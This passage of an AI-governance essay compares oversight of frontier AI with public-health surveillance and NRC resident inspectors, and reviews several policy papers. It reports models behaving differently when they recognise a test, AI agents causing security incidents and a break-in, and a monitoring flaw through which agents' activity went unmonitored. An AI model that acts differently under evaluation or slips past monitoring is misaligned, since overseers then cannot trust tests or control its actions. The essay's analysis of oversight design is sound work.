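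Some AI failures may stay hidden, whereas an air crash is obvious. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic at first failed to detect some security incidents that its own models caused during tests. An investigator who waits for an accident could miss such failures, so routine surveillance matters more, and public health is a better model for it than aviation. Epidemiologists track diseases that spread and change, often by combining reports from doctors who have each seen only a few patients. Since 1952 laboratories coordinated by the WHO have collected influenza samples, which experts now use to revise the recommended vaccine twice a year. An AI body could collect incident reports from several companies and revise its tests on a schedule. It would depend on the companies' cooperation, as the WHO depends on that of governments,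 which can refuse it. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it feared that it could not afford vaccines made from them.

The small number of frontier developers makes peer oversight and statistical comparison harder. It also makes anonymous reporting less safe, since colleagues may recognise the author of a report. But it makes close inspection easier. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, most at more than 50 nuclear plants. The same number would provide 25 for each of six AI companies. Inspecting developers would not cover the many organisations that use their models, so a safety body would also need reports from hospitals, banks and other users.

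AI test results may need to stay secret for security reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Secrecy makes public meetings and published reports less useful, and limits the role of patients or workers who lack security clearance. Independent review can still work under these conditions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already work under strict confidentiality. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the agency limits its inspectors to agreed points within a site, and the country's representatives may accompany them. An AI body could publish that a model had failed a test, and what the company must do about it, without publishing the model's dangerous answer.

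Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This makes any approval that depends on tests before release less reliable, even if the tester is honest and skilled. Monitoring ordinary use and reporting incidents remain valuable. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions only during official tests. University researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI company may not know that its model has learned to recognise tests.

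### The review of nuclear comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) examines how 43 English-language works on AI draw lessons from nuclear history. Hatz found them by searching academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then checking the reference lists of the works she selected. They cover the early control of new technologies, military strategy, international institutions and safety regulation within countries.

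The works list many of the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies dominate it, and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful in several ways without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. It can also provide warnings. The United States proposed international control in the 1946 Baruch Plan. According to one of the works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, which is a reason to avoid AI agreements that lock in one country's lead.

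This defence only partly supports the argument from analogy. A warning can be useful even when two technologies differ, but copying the NRC's inspection programme makes sense only if AI resembles nuclear power in the relevant ways. The works on domestic safety regulation are the most relevant to safety bodies, and Hatz found them quite optimistic about adapting proven methods.

Hatz's selection rules may have contributed to that optimism. She left out works that made no explicit recommendation for AI, so a study of nuclear history that found nothing worth copying might not appear. She also maps what researchers have proposed without testing whether any proposal works. She repeats other scholars' cautions that the nuclear age happened only once, that its records may be biased, and that nobody can rerun history without a particular institution.

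### The gap in coordination

Aviation, nuclear power and public health also prepare for prevention to fail. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies have neglected this. Their policies cover what each company will do if its model becomes too dangerous, but not how developers, cloud providers and governments would respond together after a model had caused harm. Mengesha argues that companies neglect this preparation because the company that prepares bears the cost, while everyone benefits.

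The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data. It draws on three existing arrangements:

- In the United States, a designated agency for each critical industry keeps regular contact with the companies that own and run its facilities.
- The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks to the WHO within a fixed time, generally 24 hours after assessing them.
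- An international scale for nuclear events lets countries describe an accident's severity in the same terms, up to level 7 for Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Mengesha thinks coordination will be harder for AI. A single failure might begin as a cyberattack and end up disabling safety controls in a biology laboratory, so no existing agency would clearly be in charge. There may also be less time to respond. The older arrangements developed over decades, often after disasters, but AI's would have to be ready before the first disaster.

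Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and companies and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, and everyone would practise in regular exercises. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, each developer could have promised to search its records within a day of any report of an attack by AI agents. OpenAI might then have realised sooner that its agents were linked to the break-in.

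Mengesha admits that companies could file impressive plans they do not intend to follow, that officials could choose the wrong scenarios, and that a full registry could create false confidence. The paper also offers no direct evidence that a registry would shorten a crisis. The international health rules are a mixed precedent, because many countries have been slow to build the capacity the rules require.

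### New institutions or adapted ones

Some people conclude from the differences between AI and these fields that AI needs its own institutions. No older regulator has had to deal at once with products that change every few months, test results that could help an attacker, and products that may detect when they are being tested. A body that copied aircraft certification could approve a model based on misleading tests and make the public less careful. Many of the scholars in Hatz's review reject copying any single institution, and several would combine functions from different ones.

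The choice also depends on facts that may change. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes widely accessible, rules like those for genetic engineering may fit better. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers critics who say software is too intangible for nuclear-style inspection. It argues that developing a model takes costly equipment and a great deal of energy, even if the trained model is intangible. This argument is convincing for the largest training runs, but it does not apply to a stolen copy of a finished model.

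Others believe that waiting for a perfect governance model would waste existing knowledge. Özcan would draw on the older industries "instead of reinventing the wheel", and the Council on Foreign Relations article says that open design questions are "not reasons to delay". Mengesha argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by practising. The pressure that silenced safety staff at NASA had little to do with rocket technology, and AI companies also have managers, budgets and deadlines.

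The case for starting early is strongest for features that are easy to change later. Someone can correct an error in a list of emergency contacts in a day, but a flawed licensing test is harder to remove because companies will have designed their products around it and officials may have written it into law. A new body could therefore begin with protected reporting, emergency exercises and inspection of how companies work, while researchers improve the tests that a licence would need.

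### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

A resident inspector is a government employee with an office at a nuclear plant. Before the programme began, inspectors from regional offices typically visited an operating reactor about twice a month, for two to five days at a time. A trial from 1974 to 1976 increased inspectors' time on site and their knowledge of the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then compared several arrangements. Round-the-clock inspection would have cost much more without making inspectors correspondingly more useful. According to *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980), a full-time inspector at each site would more than double the time on site for about 30% more money. The NRC chose that option and placed 20 inspectors in 1978. It expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident, and by 1981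 the programme covered every operating site (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*).

Resident inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and listen to employees' safety concerns, according to the *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They can move around without an escort and retrieve documents themselves. If they find a serious problem, they tell the plant's operators and alert NRC managers, who consider whether to take enforcement action.

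Congress worried that one resident inspector could not know every technical subject, and that daily contact with plant staff might make an inspector less objective. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore sends specialists to support the residents and places at least two residents at each plant. It discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and moves them after at most seven years. The agency can lose experience when it rotates residents, though. In a paper on how long postings should last, the NRC (1997) reported that its residents had become less experienced on average and that departures from the resident inspector programme had risen four years in a row.

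There is little direct evidence that resident inspectors prevent accidents. In the early programme they spent about half their time inspecting, compared with about a quarter for regional inspectors, but this is a measure of effort rather than safety. Greher and colleagues reported that plant owners in 1980 were enthusiastic about the programme but unwilling to say that it improved safety. Residents at Davis-Besse later missed the hole in the reactor's lid. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). The same article described an NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials said the cuts would not affect residents, but residents may do their job less well if fewer specialists visit.

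### Moving the resident inspector to an AI company

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the NRC's resident inspectors as a precedent for monitoring AI developers, and Charnock and colleagues give a more detailed design. Anthropic and OpenAI have already pledged to host embedded evaluators. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is good evidence that inside access can reveal new problems, although it comes from one short visit with the company's consent.

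The table shows one way to adapt the NRC's arrangement to AI. The AI column combines proposals by Charnock and colleagues with choices that follow from the differences above.

| Feature | Nuclear plant | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Federal law | A contract at present; a law would be more secure |
| What inspectors watch | Control room, equipment, repairs and logs | Agents' permissions and monitoring, training changes, and release decisions |
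| Team | At least two residents, with visiting specialists | A machine-learning engineer, a security specialist and a human-factors specialist, with visiting biologists and others |
| Hours | Mainly the working day, with some nights and weekends | The working day, plus automatic checks at all hours |
| Length of posting | Up to seven years | Perhaps two or three years, with overlapping postings |
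| Public information | Inspection reports, without sensitive security details | A detailed report at least every quarter, with secrets removed |
| Who acts on a finding | The NRC | The company's safety executive, then its board, then a public authority |

The right to enter needs the most change. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before evaluators publish their findings, whereas a nuclear plant owner cannot dismiss an NRC inspector for finding a fault. The option to withdraw might persuade a nervous company to join a first trial, but it would be a serious weakness in a permanent programme.

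The NRC was able to reject round-the-clock inspection partly because people run a plant at a pace that other people can follow. But AI agents can produce far more records than a small team could read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that another AI system could screen a company's code and experiment records and show inspectors only possible violations, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to check that the screening always ran and that nobody, including the AI, had tampered with it. They should also read a random sample of the records themselves.

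Shorter postings make sense because there are few AI companies and inspectors could easily grow close to the people they work alongside. An inspector might also want a job at the company or a rival. Charnock and colleagues recommend a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor, and note that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

Suppose an engineer changes a setting on a Friday evening, and the actions of some AI agents stop reaching the monitoring system. The inspection might go as follows:

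1. An automatic check compares the agents' use of computers with the monitoring records, finds that some activity is missing and alerts the inspectors.
2. The machine-learning engineer reproduces the fault, while the security specialist finds out which systems the agents could reach.
3. The inspectors tell the company's safety executive, who pauses the affected agents.
4. The human-factors specialist asks why the person who reviewed the change did not notice the problem.
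5. If the executive refuses to pause the agents, the inspectors go to the board and then to a public authority.
6. The next quarterly report describes the fault and states whether the company removed anything important from the text.

In the United States, the fifth step would fail if the board also refused, because no federal agency has clear power to order the pause. Inspectors could still publish their concerns later, but the agents would keep running over the weekend.

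Inspectors can be tested more safely at AI companies than at nuclear plants. A supervising body could plant harmless faults in a copy of a company's monitoring system, whereas nobody would damage a reactor to test its inspectors. The body could then record how many faults the inspectors found and how long they took, and compare teams with different professions or levels of access.
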